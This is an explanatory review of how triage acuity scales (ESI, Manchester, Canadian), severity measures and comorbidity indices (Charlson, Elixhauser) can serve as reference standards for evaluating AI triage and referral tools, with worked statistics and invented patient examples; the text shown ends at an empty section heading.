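# Acuity, comorbidity and severity of illness as benchmarks for AI triage and referral

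## What the measures grade, and why AI systems need a yardstick

Triage sorts patients by how soon they need care and where they should get it. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival, using a short conversation and a few measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. Researchers comparing two hospitals also want to know whose patients were sicker to begin with, and family doctors have to judge who needs a specialist. Medicine has four kinds of measure for these judgments: acuity, severity of illness, comorbidity and patient complexity.

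Developers now build AI systems that make these decisions or advise on them. Researchers need a benchmark to evaluate such systems, and the existing measures are the ones available. But these measures grade different things, and an AI system can closely match one of them while putting the wrong patient first.

### What each measure is for

Acuity, also called urgency, is how soon a patient needs care and at what level. Acuity scales are used to put a queue of patients in order. On the Australasian Triage Scale, each of the five levels sets a maximum wait. According to *Caregiver alignment with triage acuity levels*, a level 1 patient needs a doctor immediately, while patients at levels 2 to 5 can wait up to 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes respectively. Most US emergency departments use a different five-level scale, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), on which 1 is also the most urgent. Acuity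 describes a patient's need at one moment, so a patient at level 2 on arrival may need nothing urgent an hour later.

Severity of illness is how far disease has disturbed the body, which researchers usually express as a risk of death or organ failure. In *Severity of Illness Measures for Pediatric Inpatients*, Hessels, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain that these measures let people compare treatments and outcomes in similar populations. They are used mostly for research and administration, the paper notes, whereas early warning systems are meant to detect patients who are getting worse. If 6% of pneumonia patients die at one hospital and 3% at another, the difference means little until someone checks whether the first hospital's patients arrived sicker.

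Comorbidity is the presence of diseases besides the one under treatment. The American physician Alvan Feinstein introduced the term in 1970, and Valderas, Mercer and Fortin (2011), in *Research on patients with multiple health conditions*, quote his definition: "any distinct additional clinical entity" in a patient who has the "index disease under study". This definition treats every other condition as secondary to the index disease. That suits a researcher who is testing a cancer drug and has to account for patients who also have heart failure, but in a cardiology study the same heart failure would be the index disease. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a comorbidity. *Psychiatric readmissions and their association with physical comorbidity* lists three meanings in use: a condition that exists independently of the other one, a condition that causes the other or results from it,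 and any two conditions that occur together, whatever the cause. Kidney failure caused by diabetes is a comorbidity under the second and third meanings but not the first.

Patient complexity is how hard a patient is to care for, taking medical, mental and social circumstances together. It is the most loosely defined of the four. *Evaluation of Complexity Measurement Tools for Correlations with Health-Related Outcomes* reports that no established definition exists, and offers one in which biomedical, mental health and socioeconomic factors and the patient's preferences all affect one another. The concept was originally closer to a count of diseases and has since broadened. *What makes patients in primary care complex?* includes income, housing and health literacy in it.

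Complexity measures help people plan care and decide who should get more of it. The Institute of Medicine produced *Definition of Serious and Complex Medical Conditions* (1999) after a US presidential commission proposed that patients with "complex or serious" conditions should be able to go straight to a specialist, and health plans needed to know who those patients were. The report based the term on how hard a condition is to manage rather than on its biology. A spinal cord injury, for example, is biologically simple but very hard to manage, while a disease with intricate biology may need only one pill a day.

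The terms acuity, severity and comorbidity overlap in practice. *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians' Cognitive Load* defines acuity as the severity of a patient's illness, and notes that hospitals assign nurses by acuity because sicker patients make more work. Hessels and colleagues test whether a comorbidity index built for adults can measure severity. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is an acuity scale. In the regional triage system behind *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, the three least urgent of the five codes all cover patients at no risk of deterioration, and differ mainly in how complicated the patients' care will probably be. A single five-level scale can therefore grade danger for the most urgent patients but workload for the least urgent. Before comparing an AI system with "acuity", a researcher has to look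 up what the people who recorded it were grading.

### Three patients

Three invented patients show how far the measures come apart.

A healthy 20-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department with swollen lips and a tightening throat after eating a peanut. She has anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can close the airway within minutes and that an injection of adrenaline usually reverses. Her acuity is at the highest level, though she has no comorbidity. If the nurse measures her blood pressure and oxygen level early, both may still be near normal, and a severity score that relies on them would miss her.

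A 66-year-old man with diabetes and kidney failure, who has dialysis three mornings a week, has slipped on a step and sprained his wrist. He can wait two hours, but his comorbidity score would be among the highest in the waiting room. He is also fairly complex, because his kidney failure rules out some common painkillers and follow-up has to fit around dialysis.

Upstairs, a 45-year-old with no other disease has been on a ventilator for four days with pneumonia. Her condition is stable. Her severity is high, because her lungs cannot keep her alive unaided, but nobody has a triage decision left to make about her: she already has the bed, the machine and the nurse. (Under the staffing sense of "acuity" she would be the most acute of the three.)

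A hospital would rank the 20-year-old first among these patients by urgency, but last by chance of dying within a year.

Challen, Bradburn and Goodacre (2015), in *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department*, make the same point with a patient who has metastatic cancer (severe) and one whose face is swelling from angioedema (urgent). They define severity as the risk of a poor outcome and urgency as the potential to benefit from prompt care. They then tested whether the distinction matters in real data, using adults who came by ambulance to a hospital in Sheffield, England, in 2008 and either died or stayed as inpatients. They built one score to predict death within seven days and another to predict potential to benefit. Patients had potential to benefit if they survived after receiving a life-saving treatment from a fixed list, or died without any decision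 to withdraw or limit care.

The two scores shared only one predictor, level of consciousness. The death score also used age, breathing rate, diastolic blood pressure, oxygen level, temperature and existing respiratory disease, while the score for potential to benefit added pulse and systolic blood pressure. Age and comorbidity therefore raised the death score but did not affect the benefit score. These predictors may not hold elsewhere, since the study covered one hospital, only 84 patients in the development group had potential to benefit, and the researchers did not judge whether a treatment had helped. Still, the researchers give a convincing warning that a triage method built to predict death can put patients in the wrong order.

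### The AI systems at issue

Some AI systems assist the triage nurse. They use the patient's complaint, vital signs and sometimes the nurse's notes to suggest a triage level or flag a patient who looks worse than the level suggests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe similar software for emergency phone lines, which transcribes the call as it happens, compares it with past calls and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency. In both settings, a trained person still makes the decision.

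Symptom checkers and chatbots advise the public directly. A person types in a problem and gets a recommendation to stay at home, see a doctor this week or go to an emergency department now. Some of these tools follow a fixed questionnaire, while others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, hold an open conversation. They work without a nurse present and often without vital signs, and they depend on what the person thinks to mention.

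Referral systems handle less immediate needs than emergency triage. They read a family doctor's letter or a patient's record to determine who needs a specialist, which kind, and how soon. Urgency only partly determines the order in which patients should be seen. *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery* separates urgency (how pressing the condition is) from priority (the patient's need on a given day, which grows with waiting time). A moderately urgent patient who has waited five months may rightly go ahead of a somewhat more urgent one whose letter came yesterday.

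*Annex III* of the EU's AI Act classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, which places legal duties on the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act so that these duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for triage tools that are high-risk because they are medical devices.

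### Why no reference standard is obvious

The European Commission says these safeguards should make the systems accurate, safe and free of discrimination. Checking accuracy requires a reference standard, an answer to compare with the one a person or an AI system gives. A laboratory test can confirm a blood infection, but not that a patient should have waited 30 minutes rather than 60. Theiling, Kennedy and colleagues note in *A Method for Grouping Emergency Department Visits by Severity and Complexity* (2020) that emergency departments still have no universal standard for triage.

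For a tool that assists nurses, the easiest reference to obtain is the triage level the nurse recorded at the time, because hospitals hold millions of these records. But if the nurse was wrong, the tool gains a point for repeating the mistake and loses one for correcting it.

Triage decisions can be graded against expert opinion or later events. *Over-triage occurs when considering the patient's pain*, a study of the Korean triage scale, compares the two. Expert opinion is better in principle because experts can judge how quickly a patient needs care, which is what triage is meant to rank. But it has to be planned in advance, and experts disagree. The study therefore used later events: emergency procedures, emergency operations, hospital admission, intensive care and death within seven days.

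Such labels can badly misclassify the patients above. The 20-year-old gets her adrenaline, stays under observation for some hours and goes home. A label based on admission or death marks her as non-urgent because the treatment worked. A label that also counts emergency treatment could classify her correctly if adrenaline is on its list of treatments. If the man with the sprained wrist missed dialysis that morning because of his fall, and the hospital keeps him overnight to catch up, the first label marks him as urgent, even though his wrist and, within limits, his dialysis could have waited.

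Chatbots are even harder to score. Nobody records a triage level for a person who follows a chatbot's advice to stay home, and often nobody learns how the illness turned out. Testers usually write short invented cases, called vignettes, and ask physicians for the right answer, which again raises the problem that experts disagree. For referral systems, the specialist is the natural judge and can say after the appointment whether it was worthwhile. But specialists never see the patients who weren't referred, and the dangerous errors are among those patients. Complexity is little help as a reference here. Researchers have not agreed on its definition, and physicians often rely on experience to identify complex patients, according to *Clinical Variables Associated with Physician-Driven Inclusion in a Special Management Program*.

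### The basic statistics

Once researchers have settled on a reference standard, they can measure how closely an AI tool matches it. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are urgent by the reference standard, and the tool flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients that the tool flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients that it leaves unflagged, here 72 out of 80, or 90%.

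Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when the outcome is rare. Hessels and colleagues examined the records of 199,001 children in hospital, of whom 1,134 died. A model that predicted survival for every child would be right 99.4% of the time but would miss every death, giving it a sensitivity of zero.

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference standard does, such as level 3 instead of level 2, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Among the 100 patients above, the tool undertriaged 4 and overtriaged 8. The undertriage rate is 4% of all patients or 20% of urgent patients, so a reader who does not check the denominator can misjudge how safe the tool is. Undertriage leaves a sick person waiting, while overtriage takes up a bed or a doctor's time that someone else may need.

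Many tools produce a risk score instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. If two patients who later needed intensive care scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three who did not scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The score puts five of them in the right order and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hessels and colleagues, who use the equivalent term C-statistic, call a model good above 0.7 and strong above 0.8. When Challen and colleagues tested their scores on new patients, the score for death reached 0.74 and the score for potential to benefit reached 0.71. The second figure is uncertain, because its confidence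 interval runs from 0.59, not far above guessing, to 0.82.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example would leave it at 0.83, even though every patient would appear to be at half the risk. Calibration would reveal the change because it measures how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a tool gives 50 patients a 10% risk of needing intensive care, about 5 of them should end up there. If 10 do, the tool is poorly calibrated and understates the risk by half. A hospital that sends every patient above a 10% risk to a monitored bed needs good calibration as well as a good ranking.

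Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a nurse and an AI tool each call 20 of 100 patients urgent, and they agree on 84 of the 100. Two raters who each picked 20 patients at random would agree on about 68. They would both say "urgent" for 4 patients and "not urgent" for 64. Kappa divides the actual agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5. On a five-level scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a three-level disagreement as worse than a one-level disagreement. Neither version shows who is right. If the nurse and the tool both made the mistake of having the 20-year-old with the swollen lips wait an hour, their kappa would go up.

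## How emergency triage scales assign acuity

A nurse who follows the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) would have the 20-year-old with the swollen lips seen immediately, because the index lists anaphylaxis as a level 1 condition. Her normal blood pressure and the likelihood that she will be home by evening don't change her level.

The American emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel conceived the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in 1998. A federal agency maintained it until 2019, when the Emergency Nurses Association, a US professional body, acquired it. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 70% of US emergency departments use the ESI, while the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives 94%.

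### Four decisions in order

The nurse makes up to four decisions, labelled A to D. For the sickest patients, the first or second settles the level.

At decision A, the nurse determines whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube, a shock to the heart, a blood transfusion, or an injection of adrenaline for anaphylaxis or glucose for dangerously low blood sugar. A patient who needs one is level 1. Tests do not qualify, however urgent, so a stroke patient who needs a brain scan at once but is otherwise stable goes on to decision B. Some level 1 patients recover within hours and go home, but under the handbook, nurses should ignore that prospect when they assign the level.

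At decision B the nurse assigns level 2 if the patient is in a high-risk situation, is newly confused or drowsy, or has severe pain or distress. A patient is high-risk if they could easily deteriorate or need time-sensitive treatment. Examples include chest pain that might come from the heart, a fever during chemotherapy, and a needle-stick injury in a health worker, who may feel well but needs preventive drugs soon.

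Pain is harder to grade. The nurse should consider level 2 when a patient rates pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, but does not have to assign it. A patient with a broken arm may rate the pain at 10 and still be able to wait, with ice and painkillers, if blood supply and feeling in the arm are normal. A patient with a kidney stone and the same score belongs at level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research suggesting that nurses get decision B right only about 43% of the time.

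Patients who pass both decisions are presumed stable. At decision C, the nurse predicts how many resources they will use before a doctor can discharge, admit or transfer them. The nurse assigns level 3 for two or more resources, level 4 for one and level 5 for none.

The nurse counts types of resource, not individual tests. A blood count and a urine test are both laboratory work, so they count as one resource, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids, injected or nebulised drugs, and a specialist's consultation also count. A simple procedure such as stitching a cut adds one, and a complex one that needs sedation adds two. The physical examination, bedside tests, tablets, tetanus shots, prescriptions, splints and crutches do not count.

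At Decision D of the ESI, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. For adults, the nurse looks for a pulse above 100 beats per minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths per minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Children's limits vary by age. A reading outside the limits only prompts the nurse to reconsider the level, whereas early warning scores turn such readings into points and add them up.

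Three of the handbook's cases show how much judgement this leaves. A 28-year-old with abdominal pain, whose last period was eight weeks ago, has a pulse of 120, a breathing rate of 22 and low blood pressure. She moves from level 3 to level 2 because she may be bleeding from a pregnancy outside the womb. A 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting has a pulse of 102 and otherwise normal readings, and she stays at level 3. A 72-year-old with chronic lung disease has an infected cat bite. Her oxygen level of 91% is normal for her, and her lung disease could explain her fast breathing. But she takes steroids, which can mask a serious infection, so the nurse should move her up to level 2. A program that applied only the numerical limits would move all three women up, including the 34-year-old, who should stay at level 3.

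### One patient, three levels

The same decisions apply to the 66-year-old man on dialysis who slipped on a step and hurt his wrist. He needs no lifesaving intervention. He is alert, and he rates his pain at 8, but his hand is warm and he can feel his fingers, so decision B does not place him at level 2. He will need one resource, an X-ray, since the splint and painkilling tablets do not count. His pulse, breathing and oxygen level are normal, and he is assigned level 4. His kidney failure did not affect his level, because the ESI has no separate step for comorbidity. It can affect the level only when the nurse judges that it makes the situation risky or considers it when reading the vital signs.

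If the fall also split the skin and the cut needs stitches, the X-ray and the stitching count as two resources, so he becomes level 3. He is in hardly any more danger, but he will take up more of the department's time.

Suppose instead that he has no cut, but his fingers are cold and numb. His level rises to 2 because he could lose the use of his hand. An injured limb with a failing blood or nerve supply is a high-risk situation, so the nurse assigns that level at decision B, without counting resources.

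### Danger at the top, workload at the bottom

Levels 1 and 2 of the ESI grade danger, while levels 3 to 5 mostly grade expected resource use among patients whom the nurse considers stable. If none of these stable patients is in danger, a department gains more from knowing whom one nurse can treat quickly in a side room than from ranking small differences in risk. But the five levels are not evenly spaced points on one scale. The Emergency Nurses Association calls them "ordinal data, not interval data" and advises hospitals to report the percentage of patients at each level, because an average level has no meaning.

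Patient outcomes support this. *The emergency severity index triage algorithm version 2 is reliable and valid* (Eitel, Travers and colleagues, 2003) reports outcomes for 1,042 patients from seven emergency departments. Within 60 days, 25% of level 1 patients had died, compared with 4% at level 2, 2% at level 3, 1% at level 4 and none at level 5. Hospital admission rates were 83%, 67%, 42%, 8% and 4% for levels 1 to 5. Deaths drop most between levels 1 and 2. Admissions drop most between levels 3 and 4, which differ in whether a patient is expected to need more than one resource. A scoring rule with the same penalty for every one-level error would penalize placing a possible heart attack at level 3 instead of level 2 only as much as miscounting a urine test in a patient's resources.

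The resource count also depends on local practice, although the handbook says that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department. According to a footnote to one of its examples, a 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 where the department routinely sends a throat swab to the laboratory and level 5 where doctors treat on examination alone. Nurses can also predict resource use wrongly. *Emergency Severity Index* (2017), a Brazilian study of 538 patient records and 11 triage nurses, found a kappa of only 0.34 for agreement between the number of resources that nurses predicted on an adapted ESI and the number that patients used.

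### The Manchester and Canadian scales

About 20 senior doctors and nurses from Manchester's emergency departments developed the Manchester Triage System in the 1990s for use in their city. In *Manchester Triage System*, Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad (2026) report that at least 90% of UK departments later adopted it, and it is now among the most widely used systems in Europe.

The nurse chooses the flowchart, out of 53, that best fits the patient's main complaint, such as chest pain or shortness of breath. Each chart lists signs and symptoms called discriminators, with the most urgent at the top. Some, such as a threat to life, are on every chart, while others, such as pain typical of a heart problem, are only on the charts for certain complaints. The nurse works down the list, and the first discriminator that applies sets the category: red, orange, yellow, green or blue. Each colour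 has a maximum wait, from zero minutes for red to 240 minutes for blue. A nurse who thinks the category is wrong can override it but has to record why.

The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) also starts from the complaint. According to *Interrater Agreement Between Paramedic CTAS Scores and an Electronic CTAS Tool*, the nurse or paramedic combines the complaint with the patient's age and a quick first impression, then applies two sets of modifiers to reach a level from 1 to 5. First-order modifiers, such as vital signs, are relevant to most complaints, and second-order modifiers are specific to a few. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* lists the target times for the children's version as immediate for level 1 and within 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for levels 2 to 5.

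The nurse does not count tests on either scale, and both scales attach a time to each level, whereas the ESI sets no waiting times. The same level number can therefore mean different things on different scales. A level 3 patient on the ESI is presumed stable and needs two or more resources. On the Canadian scale, level 3 covers conditions that could progress to a serious problem requiring emergency intervention, according to *The validity of the canadian triage and acuity scale in predicting resource*. Researchers cannot pool Canadian and American triage records by matching level numbers.

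### A Dutch comparison

Dutch hospitals use several triage systems, so the systems can be compared within one country. In *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025) analysed 696,518 visits to seven emergency departments in six Dutch hospitals between 2017 and 2022. The departments used the ESI, the Manchester system or the Netherlands Triage Standard, a six-level scale that Dutch family doctors' centres and ambulance control rooms also use. The researchers merged the lowest levels of each system into one "not urgent" group. They reasoned that a good system should have few admissions and no deaths in this group.

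They report that in-hospital mortality in this group was 12.4% for the Dutch standard, 6.3% for Manchester and 0.8% for the ESI. They conclude that the ESI may be better at distinguishing low urgency from high.

Taken as death rates, these figures would be alarming, since one in eight "not urgent" patients under the Dutch standard would have died. But they are not death rates. Under the Dutch standard, 3,287 patients died in hospital, and 407 of them had come from the "not urgent" group. That is 12.4% of the deaths. The group contained 63,039 patients, so its death rate was about 0.65%. The published admission figures for the group (34.3%, 23.1% and 3.9%) have a similar flaw, because they add up shares of different totals. The paper's counts allow a recalculation:

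| | Netherlands Triage Standard | Manchester | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all visits in the "not urgent" group | 39.0% | 29.2% | 12.9% |
| Share of all in-hospital deaths that came from this group | 12.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Death rate within the group | 0.65% | 0.37% | 0.12% |
| Admission rate within the group, excluding transfers | 26% | 19% | 7% |

The order of the three systems stays the same, but the gap in mortality between the Dutch standard and the ESI shrinks from nearly sixteenfold to less than sixfold.

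Part of the remaining difference comes from how the ESI works. Patients ill enough to die in hospital usually need blood tests and a scan, which count as two resources and are enough for level 3. The ESI therefore keeps its lowest levels safe by placing most patients in level 3, which received 69% of patients at this hospital. Those patients still wait behind levels 1 and 2. Of the patients who later died in hospital, the ESI placed 38% outside the two most urgent groups, almost the same as Manchester (40%), while the Dutch standard placed 45% outside them.

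*Comment on van Wegen et al.* (Mirhaghi, 2025), a published letter, objects to treating the ESI's advantage as proof that the scale works well. Using the same data, Mirhaghi calculates that the ESI placed 11% of the patients who died in the emergency department outside its two most urgent levels, along with 40% of those who went to intensive or cardiac care. The figures were 6% and 34% for Manchester, and 4% and 28% for the Dutch standard. The ESI ranks last on these outcomes, so the choice of outcome can reverse the ranking. However, the comparison favors the Dutch standard, because its nurses put 26% of all visits in the top two groups, against 18% for the ESI, and a system that rates more people as urgent will miss fewer of the sick.

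Mirhaghi also suspects that errors concentrate in complaints such as chest pain, and the Dutch data offer some support. The ESI hospital placed only 7.5% of its chest pain patients in the top two levels, compared with 36% under Manchester and 54% under the Dutch standard. Yet the ESI handbook puts chest pain that might come from the heart at level 2. Either this hospital saw unusually harmless chest pain or its nurses departed from the handbook. Only one hospital in the study used the ESI, so the data cannot separate the effect of the scale from that of the hospital, even after van Wegen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, complaint and type of hospital.

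In *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students*, Yaowalaorng, Lokeskrawee and colleagues (2026) used a crossover design, in which the same students used the ESI and two Thai systems in random order on simulated cases. Differences between hospitals therefore cannot explain the results, but simulated patients have no outcomes to check the students' triage ratings against.

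### Do nurses agree with one another?

Reliability is whether different people give the same patient the same level. To test it, researchers have several nurses grade the same cases independently and then calculate kappa, usually weighted.

*Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System* (Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh, 2020) reports a study in which junior paramedics at a Malaysian hospital triaged 262 patients with the ESI. Senior paramedics then assigned their own levels from the written triage records without seeing the juniors' levels. The two groups agreed exactly on 217 patients (83%) and were one level apart on the other 45. Given how often each group used each level, chance alone would produce exact agreement on 31% of patients, so the unweighted kappa is (83 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 0.75.

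Weighted kappa comes in more than one version. The simplest compares the average distance between ratings with the distance expected by chance. The paramedics were on average 0.17 levels apart, and chance would have put them 0.96 levels apart, so kappa is 1 − 0.17/0.96, or 0.82. Another common version squares the distances, which gives large disagreements more weight. Here it gives 0.89. Lim and colleagues call their 0.75 for the same 262 pairs of answers a weighted kappa, but it matches the unweighted formula. Kappas from different studies, such as a study of nurses and a test of an AI tool, are comparable only if they use the same weights.

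Of the 45 disagreements, only 12 were between levels 2 and 3, where the nurse has to judge danger. The other 33 were between levels 3 and 4 or 4 and 5, which differ only in the predicted number of resources. The measured agreement may be too high, because the senior paramedics worked from what the juniors had chosen to write down and could not notice a sign the juniors had missed.

Agreement varies widely in other studies. Eitel and colleagues found weighted kappas of 0.70 to 0.80 on written cases and 0.69 to 0.87 on real patients. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, cite a range of 0.46 to 0.91 in the literature and attribute the variation to the ESI's heavy reliance on the nurse's judgement.

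Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, gave standard written cases to 87 ESI-trained nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and compared their answers with the official key. Agreement between nurses was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters, but the nurses matched the key only 59.2% of the time. A physician's summary of the study, *ESI – Every Score Inaccurate* (Smith, 2018), reports that there were 25 cases and that the nurses undertriaged 27.6% of the time and overtriaged 13.2% of the time.

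Accuracy was 76.4% for medium-acuity cases, 54% for low-acuity cases and only 44.1% for high-acuity cases, where mistakes are most dangerous. This pattern would appear if nurses tended to choose level 3 when unsure, and Hinson and colleagues note that more than half of all US visits are assigned that level. Accuracy was lower for children's cases (46.9%) than for adults' (66.2%).

The answer key came from the ESI's own teaching material, so the study measures how well nurses apply the rules, not whether the rules identify the most urgent patients. Nurses also can't see the patient in a written case, which may matter most when the patient is very sick.

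The Emergency Nurses Association cites the 59% figure as a reason for better training. Mistry and colleagues conclude instead that emergency departments need more reliable triage tools. Their data partly support that view, because all 87 nurses already had ESI training and accuracy did not differ with experience. However, one author owns a company that has developed a triage tool.

### What version 5 changed

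The 2023 revision, version 5, keeps the four decisions. Its main change is to drop two questions from decision B. The older wording prompted nurses to consider whether a patient should wait, and on crowded shifts some nurses assigned levels according to how many beds were free. The Emergency Nurses Association now tells them to grade the patient's condition, even if a level 2 patient will have to wait. A level 3 recorded under version 4 may therefore reflect a full department rather than a stable patient, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the level alone.

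Version 5 also puts more weight on abnormal vital signs in patients who seem less urgent. Its guidance for patients who are visibly collapsing is to rely on looking, listening and touching instead of delaying care for a full set of readings. The new handbook adds material on bias, including a study in which Black patients at US veterans' hospitals received less urgent levels than white patients. It also replaces practice cases from the previous edition that had reinforced bias, especially those on anxiety and sepsis. Sax and colleagues add that the accompanying course has a new examination.

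Some of the rules still conflict. For a two-month-old with a temperature of 38.5°C, the nurse should consider level 2 according to the notes to the algorithm in the 2023 handbook, but must assign at least level 2 according to the chapter on vital signs. Anyone who writes an answer key from the handbook, for nurses or for an AI system, has to decide which instruction to follow.

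## How comorbidity indices are built and what they predict

A comorbidity index summarizes a patient's long-standing diseases as a single number, which doesn't include the complaint that brought the patient in. If a dialysis patient with diabetes sprains his wrist, the index includes his diabetes and kidney failure but not the sprain. Researchers mostly use these indices to check whether two groups of patients were equally sick before comparing their outcomes, for instance when AI systems were tested in different hospitals.

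### The Charlson index

Mary Charlson and her colleagues introduced the most widely used index in *A new method of classifying prognostic comorbidity in longitudinal studies* (1987). They followed 559 patients admitted to the medical wards of one New York hospital during one month of 1984 and recorded who died within a year. *Measurement properties of comorbidity indices in maternal health research* (Aoyama, D'Souza and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team started with 29 diseases found in these patients and used a regression model to estimate how much each one raised the risk of death. They kept 19 diseases, after dropping those that raised the risk by less than 20% or whose effect could too easily be due to chance.

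The team then converted each disease's relative risk (the risk of death with the disease divided by the risk without it) into points. *An electronic application for rapidly calculating Charlson comorbidity score* (Hall, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2004) gives the cut-offs. A relative risk from 1.2 up to 1.5 gets 1 point, from 1.5 up to 2.5 gets 2, and from 2.5 up to 3.5 gets 3. Metastatic cancer and AIDS get 6 each, and a patient's score is the sum of the points for all their diseases.

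| Points | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Heart attack, heart failure, disease of the leg arteries or aorta, stroke or mini-stroke, dementia, chronic lung disease, connective tissue disease, stomach ulcer, mild liver disease, diabetes |
| 2 | Paralysis of one side, moderate or severe kidney disease, diabetes with organ damage, cancer without metastases, leukaemia, lymphoma |
| 3 | Moderate or severe liver disease |
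| 6 | Metastatic cancer, AIDS |

Some of these labels are narrower than they sound. *Rules for Completing the Charlson Comorbidity Index (CCI)*, from Lausanne's university hospital (CHUV), counts kidney disease as "moderate or severe" only with dialysis, a transplant, uraemia or a creatinine level above 265 micromoles per litre, which means the kidneys have lost most of their function.

A patient with heart failure (1 point), chronic lung disease (1) and moderate kidney disease (2) scores 4. The man on dialysis also scores 4 if diabetes damaged his kidneys, with 2 points for the kidney disease and 2 for diabetes with organ damage. In the 1984 group, 12% of patients with a score of 0 died within a year, as did 26% of those with 1 or 2, 52% with 3 or 4, and 85% with 5 or more.

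Charlson's team tested the index on 685 breast cancer patients, counting deaths from diseases other than the cancer over ten years. The death rate rose with the score, from 8% at 0 to 25% at 1, 48% at 2 and 59% at 3 or more. However, 588 patients scored 0 and only 18 scored 3 or more, so the test of high scores relied on very few people. The team called for larger studies.

Age also predicted death in the breast cancer group. According to Hall and colleagues, each extra decade multiplied the risk by 2.4 and each extra point on the index by 2.3. Since the two are nearly equal, a common version of the index adds a point for each decade of age over 50. *The Future Evolution of the Mortality Acceleration Due to the COVID-19* gives the formula that turns this combined score into a chance of surviving ten years:

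ten-year survival = 0.983^(e^(0.9 × score))

A score of 4 gives an exponent of e^3.6, or about 36.6, and 0.983 raised to that power is 0.53. A patient under 50 with the three diseases above therefore has an estimated 53% chance of surviving ten years. One point for age lowers the estimate to 21%, and two points lower it to 2%.

The patients in the 1984 data died sooner than these ten-year figures would suggest because they were all ill enough to be in hospital. About half of those with a score of 3 or 4 were dead after one year. The formula instead starts from low-risk people, 98.3% of whom would survive the decade. *Charlson Comorbidity Index*, a review of the evidence by Charlson, Carrozzino and colleagues (2022), cites a third group, 3,102 patients discharged from an emergency department. Among those with a score of 3 or 4, 31% died within a year. A score can rank patients within one group,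 but the death rate for a given score varies between groups.

Treatment has also changed since 1984. In *Updating and validating the Charlson comorbidity index and score for risk adjustment* (2011), Quan and colleagues estimated new weights from Canadian patients. Of the 17 weights, five fell to zero, three fell but stayed above zero, four rose and five stayed the same. They used both the old and new weights to predict deaths in hospital in six countries. The new weights did better in three countries, raising AUROC by at most 0.017 (from 0.808 to 0.825 in Australia), and slightly worse in the other three. Changing 12 of the 17 weights made little difference to the predictions, so no single weight should be trusted much as a measure of how dangerous that condition is.

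### Elixhauser's 30 conditions

In *Comorbidity measures for use with administrative data* (1998), Elixhauser and colleagues searched the records of 1,779,167 adults from 438 Californian hospitals (some later accounts give 439) for conditions linked to longer stays, higher charges or death in hospital. They chose 30, including several that the Charlson index leaves out, such as obesity, depression, drug and alcohol abuse, weight loss and electrolyte disorders.

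The Elixhauser measure originally did not assign points to conditions. A researcher enters each condition into a regression model as a separate yes-or-no variable, and the model estimates its effect for the patients and outcome under study. Heart failure can therefore have a large effect in a study of deaths and a small one in a study of costs. The 1998 paper advises against merging the conditions into one index, because they affect outcomes differently in different groups of patients. But 30 variables are awkward to report, and in a small study the estimates for rare conditions are unstable.

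In *A modification of the Elixhauser comorbidity measures into a point system* (2009), van Walraven and colleagues combined the Elixhauser conditions into a single score. They modelled deaths in 345,795 stays at one Ottawa hospital and kept the 21 of the 30 conditions that were independently associated with death in hospital. The score predicted death as well as the 30 separate variables (AUROC 0.763 against 0.760) and a little better than the Charlson score (0.745).

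To get the points, they divided each condition's regression coefficient by the smallest one in the model and rounded the result. Sharma, Schwendimann and colleagues (2021) repeated the method on 6.09 million Swiss hospital stays in *Comparing Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices with different weightings*. The smallest coefficient, for uncomplicated diabetes, was 0.084. Metastatic cancer multiplied the odds of death by 4.09, so its coefficient was the natural logarithm of 4.09, or 1.41. Dividing that by 0.084 and rounding gives 17 points. Deficiency anaemia multiplied the odds by 0.54, and since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, it scored −7.

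Van Walraven's weights run from 12 for metastatic cancer to −7 for drug abuse. The patient with heart failure (7), chronic lung disease (3) and kidney failure (5) scores 15. This score cannot be compared with the Charlson score of 4, because the two indices use different units and predict death over different periods.

### Where the diagnoses come from

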